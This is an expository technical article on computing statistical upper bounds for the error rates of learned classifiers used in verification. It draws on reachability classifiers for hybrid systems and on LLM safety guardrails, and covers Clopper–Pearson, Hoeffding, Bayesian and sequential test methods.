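# Statistical guarantees on the accuracy of learned classifiers in verification

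## What a sampled guarantee says about a learned classifier

A statistical guarantee on a learned classifier is an upper limit on its error rate, computed from a finite sample of labelled inputs and stated with a chosen degree of confidence. In verification, the work of checking that a system meets a stated requirement, some checks are trustworthy but take too long, or need too much of an expert's time, to run on every input. Engineers then train a classifier, often a neural network, to reproduce the slow check's answers, and use the classifier instead. It is fast but sometimes wrong. Finding its exact error rate would mean running the slow check on every possible input, so the analyst tests the classifier on a sample and allows for sampling error.

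### A slow check and its fast substitute

A hybrid system combines continuous motion with discrete modes. In a car's cruise control, for example, the speed changes smoothly while the controller switches between accelerating, holding the speed and two levels of braking. *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (Phan, Paoletti and colleagues, 2018) describes such a controller with three continuous variables (the gap between the car's speed and the cruise speed, a running total that the controller uses for corrections, and a clock), six modes and eleven transitions between modes. The car is in an unsafe state when it travels 1 m/s or more below its reference speed. Phan and colleagues call a starting state positive if the system can reach an unsafe state from it within ten seconds, and negative if it cannot. Their model leaves some choices open, so one starting state may have many possible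 futures, and the state is positive if any of them reaches an unsafe state in that time.

Labelling a state takes an oracle, a slow or computationally demanding procedure that supplies correct labels. For models of this kind the oracle is dReal, a solver that looks for values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities. Its finding that no solution exists is a proof, but its finding that one does exist holds only up to a preset precision. Phan and colleagues therefore run dReal up to twice per state. They first try to prove that no path from the state leads to an unsafe one, and label the state negative if they succeed. Otherwise they try to refute the claim that the state is harmless, and label it positive if they succeed. If both attempts fail, the state remains undecided. They planned to label any such state positive, the cautious choice, but none arose in their evaluation.

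The trained network answers in about one millisecond. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023) explain in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* that this speed matters because a monitor running alongside the system has to catch a coming violation early enough for a fail-safe controller to take over, and that full model checking generally takes too much computation to keep up.

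The same problem arises with guardrails for language models, which are classifiers that label a prompt or an output as acceptable or as a breach of a safety policy. Here the oracle is usually a human annotator or another language model. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Meta's widely used Llama-Guard-3-8B flagged 85% of a curated set of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless cases.

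### The form of the guarantee

The training set consists of the labelled inputs used to set the network's parameters. The test set consists of labelled inputs that played no part in building or choosing the network. Phan and colleagues mostly used 20,000 states for training and 10,000 for testing. Both sets are samples from a distribution, which sets how probable each input is. The simplest distribution for cruise control makes every allowed state equally probable. Another weights the states by how often the running system would visit them.

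Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, separates what an analyst wants to know from what an analyst can count. The true error rate of a classifier c is the probability that c is wrong on a fresh input x with label y from the distribution D:

err(c) = Pr( c(x) ≠ y ), for (x, y) from D.

Langford treats D as unknown, whereas in the reachability example the engineers choose D themselves but cannot label infinitely many states. The empirical error rate is the fraction of a sample that the classifier gets wrong. Langford uses the raw count of errors, which is this fraction multiplied by the sample size m. A network that errs on 5 of 10,000 test states has an empirical error rate of 0.05%, and its true error rate may be somewhat higher or lower.

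Samples are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., when all of them come from one distribution and none carries information about another. Each test input then behaves like a toss of the same biased coin, with the true error rate as the chance of an error, and this is what lets an analyst reason from the count back to the rate. The resulting guarantee has the form

Pr( err(c) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ, where the outer probability ranges over i.i.d. samples of size m.

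With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the true error rate is at most ε. The error bound is ε, the failure probability is δ, and the confidence is 1 − δ. Langford computes ε from δ and the errors in the sample, so a sample with fewer errors gives a smaller ε. An analyst can also fix ε beforehand and test whether the sample supports it, as Phan and colleagues do. Authors use these letters differently (δ in Phan and colleagues is a margin in a statistical test), but here they keep the meanings above.

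### Two probabilities about different things

Both ε and δ are probabilities, but ε bounds the chance that the network errs on a new input, while δ bounds the chance that the test set produces a false bound. If ε is 0.1% and the bound is true, the network errs on average on at most one in 1,000 new states from D. If 1,000 teams each drew their own test set for the same network and published a bound with δ = 5%, on average at most 50 of those bounds would be false. No team could tell whether its own bound was one of them. So 95% confidence does not mean that 95% of the network's verdicts are right, and a bound that is false because of an unlucky test set stays false however many states the car meets.

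Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, make the difference visible in their notation. They certify regions from which a learned controller can fly a racing drone safely, and they write one probability inside the other, each with a subscript: the outer one ranges over the sampled data and the inner one over fresh starting states. The sample size they use is

N ≥ (2/ε) × ( ln(1/δ) + d ),

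where d counts the quantities that the method fits to the sample, a single one for their trajectory bound. With ε = 1% and δ = 5% the rule asks for 800 samples. Making δ fifty times smaller, 0.1%, raises the number only to 1,582. Making ε ten times smaller raises it to 7,992. Confidence is cheap because δ enters through a logarithm, and a low error bound is expensive. A report that boasts of 99.9% confidence has therefore bought the less costly of the two, and the figure to look at is ε.

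### False positives, false negatives and two ways to count misses

In the cruise-control example, a false positive is a safe state that the network labels unsafe, which causes an unnecessary intervention. A false negative is an unsafe state that the network labels safe, which can cause a crash. For a guardrail, a false positive blocks a harmless answer and a false negative lets a harmful one through. Cairoli and colleagues instead call a state positive if it satisfies the safety property, so in their tutorial the dangerous error is the false positive.

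A larger trap lies in the denominator. The miss rate is the probability that a truly unsafe input is classified as safe, among unsafe inputs only. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, define the false-negative rate of an automated judge in this sense. The joint false-negative probability is the probability that an input is unsafe and also classified as safe, among all inputs. Phan and colleagues count this way: their "FN rate" divides the number of false negatives by the size of the whole test set. The two are linked by the share of unsafe inputs:

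joint false-negative probability = miss rate × share of unsafe inputs.

If half of the 10,000 states in a test set are unsafe and a network calls 10 of the unsafe states safe, the joint rate is 10/10,000, or 0.1%, and the miss rate is 10/5,000, or 0.2%. The miss rate is twice the joint rate because half the states are unsafe, and this ratio grows as unsafe states become rarer.

| Share of states that are unsafe | Largest miss rate compatible with a joint bound of 0.1% |
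|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 100% |

In the bottom row, a network that labels every state safe meets the bound. A joint bound is reasonable when the concern is how often the whole system goes wrong, since it accounts for how rarely danger arises, but it is a poor measure of whether the network can recognise danger. The main theorem of Smith and colleagues gives a joint bound, limiting the probability that a state is unsafe and their certificate counts it as safe. They describe this as the chance of classifying an unsafe state as safe, which could be read as a miss rate, and only the formula shows that the bound is joint.

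### How a formal proof differs

A formal proof covers every input in a stated set, without exception. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, obtain one for a learned reachable set. Their network computes a value for each state and time, and the sign of the true value determines whether the state can reach the target. The true value function satisfies a known differential equation. A solver searches the whole domain for a point where the network violates the equation by more than a set tolerance. Each such point goes back into training, and the loop ends when the solver proves that none is left. It follows that the learned value lies within a fixed margin of the true value everywhere in the domain, so any state whose learned value exceeds the margin certainly cannot reach the target. (They also write ε for the margin, but theirs is a distance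 between values and not a probability.)

A sampled guarantee is weaker than a proof because it permits errors on up to a fraction ε of the inputs and doesn't show where they are. If the errors cluster in one region of the state space, a car that enters that region may encounter many in a row. But sampling places far fewer restrictions on the system. Solanki and colleagues demonstrate their proof on a textbook system with two variables, position and velocity, and the solver's task is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. Phan and colleagues were able to sample and test a helicopter model with 29 variables.

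Much of what a proof shows about a guardrail depends on the set it covers. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) draws boxes around the internal activations that known toxic prompts produce in a guardrail. The guardrail's last layer is simple enough that checking the worst corner of a box verifies the whole box. In all three classifiers they trained, every configuration of boxes contained a point that the classifier would score as harmless, although the classifiers did well on ordinary test metrics. The proof therefore failed, but this does not show a high error rate. A point inside a box need not correspond to any prompt that a person could type, and Kezins and colleagues could not turn the points back into text. The boxes also matched harmful content loosely. For the largest model, a single box contained only 23% of held-out toxic prompts, so even a successful proof would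 have left most of them uncovered.

### Assumptions, and what happens when the oracle errs

The sampled guarantee rests on four assumptions. The classifier is fixed before anyone sees the test labels, which rules out picking the best of many candidates on the same test set. The labels are correct. The samples are independent, which successive states along one trajectory are not. The test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the classifier receives in use. Llama-Guard, for example, missed 15% of the curated violations but 46% when the inputs were attacks on tool-using agents from the AgentDojo benchmark. Langford lists independent draws from D as the only unverifiable assumption in his model. His D is a distribution over pairs of input and label, so his theorem still holds when the oracle is faulty, but the bound then limits how often the classifier disagrees with the oracle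 rather than how often it is wrong.

How far that is from the truth depends on the oracle. Cairoli and colleagues note that a model checker is precise only up to the accuracy of the system's model. Suppose the cruise-control model omits headwinds. The oracle will mislabel some states, the network will learn the same mistakes, and the test set will repeat them, so the measured disagreement can be close to zero while the network is wrong about the real car. A simple inequality limits the damage. The network is wrong about the truth only if it disagrees with the oracle or the oracle itself is wrong, so

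true error rate ≤ ε + η,

where η is the oracle's own error rate on the same distribution. With ε = 0.1% and η = 1%, the defensible bound is 1.1%. A larger test set shrinks ε and leaves η where it was.

Guardrails face a harder problem because there is no program to check their verdicts against. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, if every string is a possible output, an exact guard exists only when the set of forbidden outputs is decidable. A guard that only inspects outputs cannot exactly enforce a rule that defines the forbidden ones by their meaning or effect, even if the guard is a language model.

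In practice the labels often come from a language model acting as judge. Feng and colleagues relate the failure rate that such a judge reports to the true one:

reported rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate.

Here TPR is the probability that the judge flags a real failure and FPR the probability that it flags a success. For a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, a true rate of 2% shows up as 6.7%, and a true rate of 50% as 47.5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the same identity and concludes that the reported rate is unbiased only for a perfect judge. (Strictly, the two errors also cancel at one particular true rate, a third for this judge, but nobody can count on being there.)

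The equation can be solved for the true rate if the judge's TPR and FPR are known, but these also have to be estimated from a sample. Feng and colleagues estimate them from a small set of human labels and lower the pass mark to allow for the uncertainty. Suppose there are 100 human labels, 25 of them failures, and 10,000 labels from the judge just described. The aim is to certify a true failure rate below 25%, with a 5% chance of wrongly passing a model at that limit. A true rate of 25% corresponds to a reported rate of 26.25%. If the judge's TPR and FPR were known exactly, their formula would set the pass mark at about 25.5%. Estimating them from the human sample lowers it to about 22.2%. Nearly all of the safety margin is due to the small number of human labels, so adding more judge labels would barely reduce it.

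Human labels can be wrong too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that rates measured against human labels describe agreement with the annotator. These rates can be corrected if the annotators' own error rates are known and if, given the true answer, the judge's mistakes are independent of the annotators' mistakes. If the judge and the annotators misread the same kinds of text, their mistakes are not independent and the corrected rate is also biased.

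## Error bounds from a held-out test set

The test-set bound needs only one observation, the number of errors that a finished classifier makes on fresh labelled inputs. Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, worked out the statistics for any random sample in which each individual either has or lacks a given property, and drew charts for choosing a sample size. Langford applies their method to classifiers, with misclassification as the property.

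### From an error count to a bound

Suppose a classifier has a true error rate p and the analyst runs it on n independent inputs from the distribution D. Any particular set of j errors has probability p^j × (1 − p)^(n−j), and there are C(n, j) ways to choose which j inputs go wrong. The number of errors K therefore follows the binomial distribution, and the chance of seeing k errors or fewer is

Pr( K ≤ k | p ) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n−j), summed over j from 0 to k.

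This formula predicts the count from a given rate, but the analyst needs to infer the rate from the observed count. Clopper and Pearson's method discards the values of p under which a count as low as the one observed would be too improbable.

Take 2 errors in 100 test inputs, with δ = 5%. If the true error rate were 4%, two errors or fewer would turn up in 23% of test sets, so 4% stays in the running. At 5% the chance is 12%. At 8% it is 1.1%, which is less than δ, so the analyst discards 8%. The chance falls steadily as p rises and crosses 5% at p = 6.2%. That is the error bound, about three times the empirical error rate. In general,

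ε = the largest p for which Pr( K ≤ k | p ) ≥ δ.

Langford calls this operation binomial tail inversion. If the bound ε is below the true rate p, the analyst has discarded p, which happens only if the observed count k is so low that Pr( K ≤ k | p ) < δ. Counts that low form the bottom tail of the distribution, which has a total probability below δ, so the chance of drawing a test set that gives a false bound is at most δ, whatever p is.

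No simple formula gives ε for every k, but statistical software finds it at once. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, sets out the identity that makes this easy. A binomial tail equals an area under the curve of a beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1 with two shape parameters. The bound is then a quantile:

ε = Beta⁻¹( 1 − δ ; k + 1, n − k ).

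In a spreadsheet the example above is BETA.INV(0.95, 3, 98), which returns 0.062.

### When the test set shows no errors

With k = 0 only one term of the sum is left, (1 − p)^n. Setting it equal to δ gives ε = 1 − δ^(1/n), and solving for the sample size gives

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ( −ln(1 − ε) ).

| Error bound ε | n at 95% confidence | n at 99% confidence | n at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 135 |
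| 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |

Confidence is cheap here too: moving from 95% to 99.9% multiplies n by only 2.3.

For small ε, −ln(1 − ε) is close to ε, so the bound is close to ln(1/δ)/n. At 95% confidence ln(1/δ) is 2.996, and rounding it up to 3 gives the "rule of three", which says that after n trials with no event, the event's probability is at most about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report complication rates of zero in series of more than 30 patients. The rule gives a larger bound than the exact calculation, so it is conservative. For 30 clean trials it gives 10% where the exact bound is 9.5%, and for 299 the two differ by less than 0.01 percentage points.

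A test that finds no errors is weaker evidence than it looks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how often a model that sometimes produces harmful outputs would produce none on a public suite of harmful prompts. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would produce none on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT 73.1% of the time, and none on the 520 prompts of AdvBench 59.4% of the time. Zero harmful outputs in 520 prompts supports an upper bound of 0.57% on the true rate, and zero in 2,100, the size of the largest suite the paper reviews, supports a bound of 0.14%. These figures treat the prompts as roughly independent.

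Many software packages return a two-sided interval by default, which can mislead an engineer who wants only an upper bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses such an interval for the chance that a language model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The interval allocates half of δ to each limit, so after zero events the upper limit is 1 − (δ/2)^(1/n). For 299 clean inputs that is 1.23%, compared with 1.00% for a one-sided bound. The lower limit is zero in any case, so the engineer gains nothing from the half of δ allocated to it.

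Because error counts are whole numbers, the chance of a false bound is usually smaller than δ. The lowest bound that 299 test inputs can produce is 0.997%, so a classifier with a true error rate below that can never receive a false one. The chance of a false bound is 4.95% at a true rate of 1% and falls to 2.0% at 1.3%. It returns to 5% just above 1.58%, where a test set with a single error also gives too low a bound. Langford's description of the bound as "essentially, perfectly tight" is fair for the worst true rates but not for those in between. According to Thulin, this caution makes the two-sided exact interval longer than the usual normal one by about 1/n on average for large n, which is how much one extra error changes the observed error rate.

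### When errors appear

Phan and colleagues' networks made some errors on their test states, as most real classifiers do. Suppose a network errs on 10 of 10,000 test states, an empirical error rate of 0.1%. The exact 95% upper bound on its true error rate is Beta⁻¹(0.95; 11, 9,990), or about 0.17%.

When errors are rare, the bound depends almost entirely on the count, and the rule of three extends to a list of multipliers. At 95% confidence the bound is close to the multiplier divided by n:

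| Errors observed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 3.00 | 4.74 | 6.30 | 7.75 | 16.96 |
| Inputs needed for ε = 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 | about 1,690 |

The first error raises the required sample by 174, and each later error raises it by less. The ratio of the multiplier to the number of errors slowly falls toward 1, and at ten errors it is 1.7. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying control policies trained by trial and error, shows the same pattern for a looser target. To certify a failure rate of 5% at 90% confidence in a simulated-robot task, it needs 45 episodes if none fail, 77 if one fails, 105 if two fail and 132 if three fail.

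An engineer should therefore plan for a few errors in the test. A team that expects a true error rate of 0.5% and wants to certify a bound of 1% will probably fail with 299 inputs, because the chance of seeing no errors is only 22%. With 1,690 inputs, the expected number of errors is between 8 and 9, and up to 10 are allowed. The team also has to fix n before seeing any outcomes, as *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) requires of its audits, because adding inputs after a disappointing result raises the chance of a false bound above δ.

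### Simpler formulas and where they go wrong

Before computers made the exact calculation easy, analysts used formulas they could evaluate by hand, and these remain common. Two of them give valid bounds that are looser than the exact one. The most familiar, the normal approximation, can give a bound that is too low when errors are rare.

The binary-KL bound, also known as the Chernoff bound, replaces the binomial tail with a simpler expression that is never smaller. It measures the gap between an empirical rate q and a candidate rate p by

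KL( q ‖ p ) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ).

If the true error rate p is above k/n, the probability of k or fewer errors in n test examples is at most exp( −n × KL( k/n ‖ p ) ). The upper bound on the error rate is the largest p for which this expression is at least δ, or equivalently, for which KL( k/n ‖ p ) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n. This bound is looser than the exact method's when k > 0, because the expression overstates the probability. The two methods give the same bound after zero errors, since KL( 0 ‖ p ) = −ln(1 − p).

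Hoeffding's inequality loosens the bound further by using the fact that KL( q ‖ p ) is at least 2(p − q)². That produces a formula with no equation to solve:

ε = k/n + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The square-root margin in Hoeffding's bound does not depend on the number of errors. It has to be wide enough for a classifier that is wrong half the time, whose error count varies most from one test set to another, so it is wider than necessary for a classifier that is almost always right. If a classifier makes no errors on the test set, certifying an error rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence takes 14,979 inputs with Hoeffding's bound and 299 with the exact bound. Certifying 0.1% takes about 1.5 million and 2,995. The number of inputs needed to certify an error rate of at most ε grows with 1/ε² for Hoeffding's bound and with 1/ε for the exact bound.

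The normal approximation treats the empirical rate q = k/n as if it followed a bell curve and adds a multiple of its estimated standard deviation:

ε ≈ q + z × √( q(1 − q)/n ), with z = 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound.

| Test result | Exact | Binary-KL | Hoeffding | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 errors in 299 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 7.08% | 0% |
| 10 errors in 10,000 | 0.170% | 0.198% | 1.32% | 0.152% |
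| 100 errors in 1,000 | 11.7% | 12.5% | 13.9% | 11.6% |
| 500 errors in 1,000 | 52.6% | 53.9% | 53.9% | 52.6% |

The four methods give similar results in the bottom row, so the choice matters little for a classifier that does no better than a coin. In a comparable case from Langford, with 38 errors in 100 and a total failure probability of 10%, Hoeffding's formula puts the true error rate between 26% and 50%, and the exact method puts it between 30% and 47%. Classifiers used in verification belong in the top two rows, where Hoeffding's bound is much looser than the data justify and the normal approximation is too low. Hoeffding's inequality is still useful for graded scores. If an oracle rates each failure between 0 and 1 by severity, the total no longer follows a binomial distribution, but Hoeffding's inequality still bounds the average. *COIN* (2025), which lets a language model answer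 only the questions it is likely to get right, derives both the exact and the Hoeffding limit for the rate of wrong answers.

The normal approximation gives an absurd bound of 0% after 299 inputs with no errors, but it also fails when its bound looks reasonable. If the true error rate is 1% and the test set has 299 inputs, the normal bound falls below 1% whenever the sample contains at most one error, which happens about 20% of the time. A bound reported at 95% confidence is then false four times as often as it should be. Langford found the same fault when he trained decision trees on a collection of public datasets. The common practice of adding two standard deviations gave some limits above 100% or below 0%, and an interval of zero width for a perfect test score. Thulin's expansion shows that, for rare errors, the exact 95% bound exceeds the normal one by roughly 1.6/n, or about 1.6 errors,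 which is serious when the test finds 2 errors but trivial when it finds 500.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured such failures for small tests of language models in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (the CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples). They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they simulated 200 independent test sets of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained it 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed data, also fell short. The Wilson interval, which uses the standard deviation implied by each candidate accuracy instead of the one estimated from the sample,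 came close to 95% even for small tests, as did a Bayesian interval. The Clopper–Pearson interval contained the true accuracy often enough but was wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval.

That recommendation suits benchmark scores better than safety claims. Their main simulation averages over accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 1, so it provides little information about a classifier with an error rate near 0.1%. An interval whose coverage averages near 95% can also have lower coverage at particular true rates. With zero errors in 299 cases, the one-sided Wilson bound is 0.90%, but a classifier whose true error rate is just above that has about a 6.7% chance of getting a false bound. Keeping that chance to at most 5% for every possible true rate requires the exact bound. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*,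 simulated 10 to 250 cases at fixed success rates from 50% to 95%, and her results are consistent with this. Coverage of the normal interval sometimes fell to 60% or less for small samples and high success rates. The Clopper–Pearson interval always reached 95% coverage, while the Wilson interval was slightly narrower and had slightly lower coverage.

### Separate bounds for misses and false alarms

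The same calculation bounds the miss rate if the analyst counts only truly unsafe inputs. If the test set contains m unsafe inputs and the classifier labels k of them safe, the bound is Beta⁻¹(1 − δ; k + 1, m − k). *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses this bound to limit the share of attacks that a guardrail misses. The method splits the labelled data into malicious and benign examples and assumes that, given the two counts, each group is an independent random sample from its class. A random test set satisfies this assumption, and so does one in which the engineers decide beforehand how many examples of each class to collect.

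An engineer usually wants to bound the miss rate and the false alarm rate at once. If each bound has a failure probability of 5%, the probability that both hold could be as low as 90%, because the chance that at least one fails can be as large as the sum of the two chances. To keep the total failure probability within δ, the engineer can split it into δ₁ for misses and δ₂ for false alarms, with δ₁ + δ₂ = δ. This split relies on the union bound, which does not require the two counts to be independent. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which certifies image classifiers that decline to answer on doubtful inputs, uses the union bound even for tests that share examples.

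Suppose a network is tested on 10,000 random states, 500 of them unsafe. It misses 3 of the unsafe states and raises false alarms on 95 of the 9,500 safe ones. With δ = 5% split equally between the two bounds, the miss rate is at most 1.74% and the false-alarm rate at most 1.22%, and both bounds hold together with 95% confidence. An engineer who worries more about misses can allocate 4.5% to the miss bound and 0.5% to the false-alarm bound, which lowers the miss bound to 1.57% and raises the false-alarm bound to 1.29%. The engineer has to choose the split before seeing the counts.

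The two bounds are close although the test set contains 19 times as many safe states as unsafe ones. Only the 500 unsafe states among the 10,000 labeled states help estimate the miss rate. Anglin makes the same point about recall, the share of positive cases that a classifier finds. Certifying a miss rate of at most 1% takes 299 unsafe inputs with no miss. If one state in a hundred is unsafe, a random sample needs about 29,900 states to include that many unsafe ones.

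### Why the size of the classifier does not matter

The derivation assumes only that the classifier is right or wrong on each input, with the same probability every time, so the classifier's internal structure doesn't matter. Langford therefore states the theorem for every distribution D and every classifier, without mentioning the set from which the learning algorithm picked it. A guardrail with eight billion parameters and a rule with one threshold both require 299 test inputs, all classified correctly, for a bound of 1%. So do the classifiers for Phan and colleagues' cruise control with three variables and their helicopter with 29.

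The number of variables may still affect the result indirectly. A larger state space may be harder to learn, in which case the network makes more errors on the test set and the bound rises. The oracle may also take longer to label each state. But the bound remains valid, and it has no extra term for the number of variables.

This generality depends on fixing the classifier before anyone sees the test labels. Otherwise, a lookup table that memorised the labels would score perfectly on the test set and be useless on other inputs. The same problem arises when an engineer retrains the network on the test errors and reports a new bound from the same test set. The engineer therefore can't train on the test labels, which is a drawback when labels are scarce.

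### Bayesian bounds and the weight of the prior

The confidence level of a Clopper–Pearson bound describes how often the method gives a valid bound over random draws of the test set. A bound of 1% at 95% confidence therefore does not mean that the true error rate has a 95% probability of being below 1%. Assigning a probability to the error rate itself requires a prior, a distribution that expresses what the analyst believed about the rate before the test.

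The usual prior is a beta distribution because it makes the arithmetic simple. If the prior is Beta(a, b) and the classifier makes k errors on n test inputs, the updated distribution, or posterior, is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). Its 95% quantile is an upper credible bound, meaning that the true error rate lies below it with 95% probability, given the prior and the data. The prior acts like earlier test data with a errors and b correct answers. The Clopper–Pearson bound has the same form with a = 1 and b = 0, as if the analyst had already seen one error.

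Common priors include the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which gives equal weight to every error rate, and the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1. An engineer with experience of similar networks might instead pick Beta(1, 999), which has a mean error rate of 0.1%.

| Method | Bound after 0 errors in 299 | Bound after 10 errors in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 1.00% | 0.170% |
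| Uniform prior | 0.99% | 0.170% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.64% | 0.163% |
| Beta(1, 999) prior | 0.23% | 0.154% |

The choice of prior changes the bound by about a tenth when the test finds ten errors, and by a factor of four when it finds none. In the bottom row, the prior contributes the equivalent of 999 correct answers and the test contributes 299, so most of the apparent evidence is the engineer's opinion.

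Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, examined the bound's sensitivity to the prior with a medical example. A new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue visible on a scan, caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, while the old agent was known to cause them in about 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk. With a prior that had an average of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%, the bound fell to 0.11%. Priors that statisticians call uninformative also gave different bounds, some arbitrarily close to zero. Winkler and colleagues see this as a reason to state one's real beliefs openly, since a uniform prior implies a 50% chance that more than half of all patients will react, which nobody believes.

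Bowyer and colleagues prefer the uniform prior, so that the test results determine the interval. Their simulation favors this prior because they drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution. With other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide for small tests but improved with more data. The case against an optimistic prior is stronger for a safety claim, because the person choosing the prior often wants the classifier approved. A regulator who does not share that prior has no reason to accept the resulting bound, whereas the exact bound holds regardless of prior beliefs.

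Winkler and colleagues have a strong objection to using an upper bound in a further calculation. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive for certain metabolic disorders in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. To find the probability that she was ill, they needed the test's false-positive rate. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.023%, and with one baby in 250,000 affected, the probability of illness is 1.8%. With the average of their posterior, a rate of 0.007%, it is 5.3%. The upper bound therefore made the illness look about a third as likely. In the same way, an operator who uses the upper bound on a monitor's false-alarm rate to judge whether an alarm is real will underestimate the probability that it is.

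## Certifying a classifier that predicts unsafe states

A Clopper–Pearson bound requires the analyst to choose the sample size before the test. A flawless network therefore needs as many labels as a mediocre one, and if a network falls just short, the analyst can't collect more labels and test again. To certify their reachability networks without fixing the sample size, Phan and colleagues used an existing test in which the analyst checks the evidence as labels arrive and stops once it is strong enough.

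### Six systems and how well the networks learned them

Phan and colleagues tried their method, Neural State Classification, on six systems. For a deterministic model, one simulation from a state determines its label. Only nondeterministic models, such as cruise control, need the slower dReal solver. The table shows the results for their default network, which has three hidden layers of ten neurons with sigmoid (S-shaped) activations. They trained it on 20,000 states drawn uniformly and tested it on 10,000 more.

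| System | Unsafe when | Size | Accuracy | False negatives, as a share of all states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum on a cart | it leans more than 45° | 2 variables | 99.98% | 0% |
| Cruise control | the car is 1 m/s or more too slow | 3 variables | 99.95% | 0.01% |
| Quadcopter | it hits the ground | 7 variables | 99.83% | 0.10% |
| Spiking neuron | its voltage undershoots the resting level | 2 variables | 99.81% | 0.10% |
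| Helicopter | it hits the ground | 29 variables | 98.49% | 0.84% |
| Engine air-fuel control | the mixture is more than 50% off target | 5 equations and a controller | 96.68% | 1.28% |

The best result is two errors in 10,000 states, both false alarms. Phan and colleagues attribute the two weak results to the helicopter's many variables and the engine's strongly nonlinear equations. Training on one million states instead of 20,000 raised the helicopter network's accuracy to 99.92% and cut its false negatives from 0.84% to 0.04%. The same change raised the engine network's accuracy to 99.25%, with 0.33% false negatives. Using fifty times as many labels cut the helicopter network's errors about nineteenfold but the engine network's only about fourfold.

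They also trained five other classifiers: a similar network with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged; a shallow network with one hidden layer; a support vector machine; a decision tree; and a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each state the label of the closest training state. The ReLU network matched the best accuracy, 99.98%, on cruise control. The nearest-neighbour rule was only 67.39% accurate on the helicopter, where most states have no close neighbour among the 20,000 training points.

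These are all empirical rates. Phan and colleagues attach two-sided 99% Clopper–Pearson intervals to them. For the pendulum network, which produced no false negatives, the upper limit on the false negative rate is 0.06%. They also show how to trade one kind of error for the other. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1, and by default a state counts as unsafe at 0.5 or above. Lowering that cut-off to 0.06 removed every false negative from the neuron network's results and lowered accuracy by 0.37 percentage points. For the quadcopter, a cut-off of 0.16 also removed every false negative and lowered accuracy by 0.12 points. An engineer who chooses the cut-off by counting false negatives on the test set needs fresh states to compute any bound on the adjusted classifier.

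### The sequential probability ratio test

Phan and colleagues required an accuracy of at least 99.7%, or an error rate of at most 0.3%. Reliably distinguishing an error rate of 0.299% from one of 0.301% would take an impractically large sample, so they leave a gap of 0.1 percentage points on either side of the limit, called the indifference region. They then use Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test to decide between the hypothesis that the error rate is at most 0.2% and the hypothesis that it is at least 0.4%.

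After each labelled state the analyst compares how well the two error rates at the edges of the gap explain the results so far. With k errors among m states, the likelihood ratio is

R = ( 0.004^k × 0.996^(m−k) ) / ( 0.002^k × 0.998^(m−k) ).

R starts at 1. Each correct answer multiplies it by 0.996/0.998, which is about 0.998, and each error doubles it. A small R therefore favours the good hypothesis and a large R the bad one. The analyst stops at either of two thresholds:

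pass the network if R ≤ δ/(1 − α), and fail it if R ≥ (1 − δ)/α.

As before, δ is the chance of a false guarantee, which in this test means passing a network whose error rate is 0.4% or more. Similarly, α is the chance of failing a network whose error rate is 0.2% or less. Phan and colleagues set both to 1%, so the thresholds are 1/99 and 99. If the test statistic falls between them, the analyst labels another state.

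If the network makes no errors, R falls to 1/99 after ln(99)/0.002006 = 2,291 states, where 0.002006 is the amount by which one correct answer lowers ln R. An error raises ln R by 0.693, and it takes about 346 further correct answers to undo that. The number of states needed to pass is therefore close to

2,291 + 346.5 × (number of errors).

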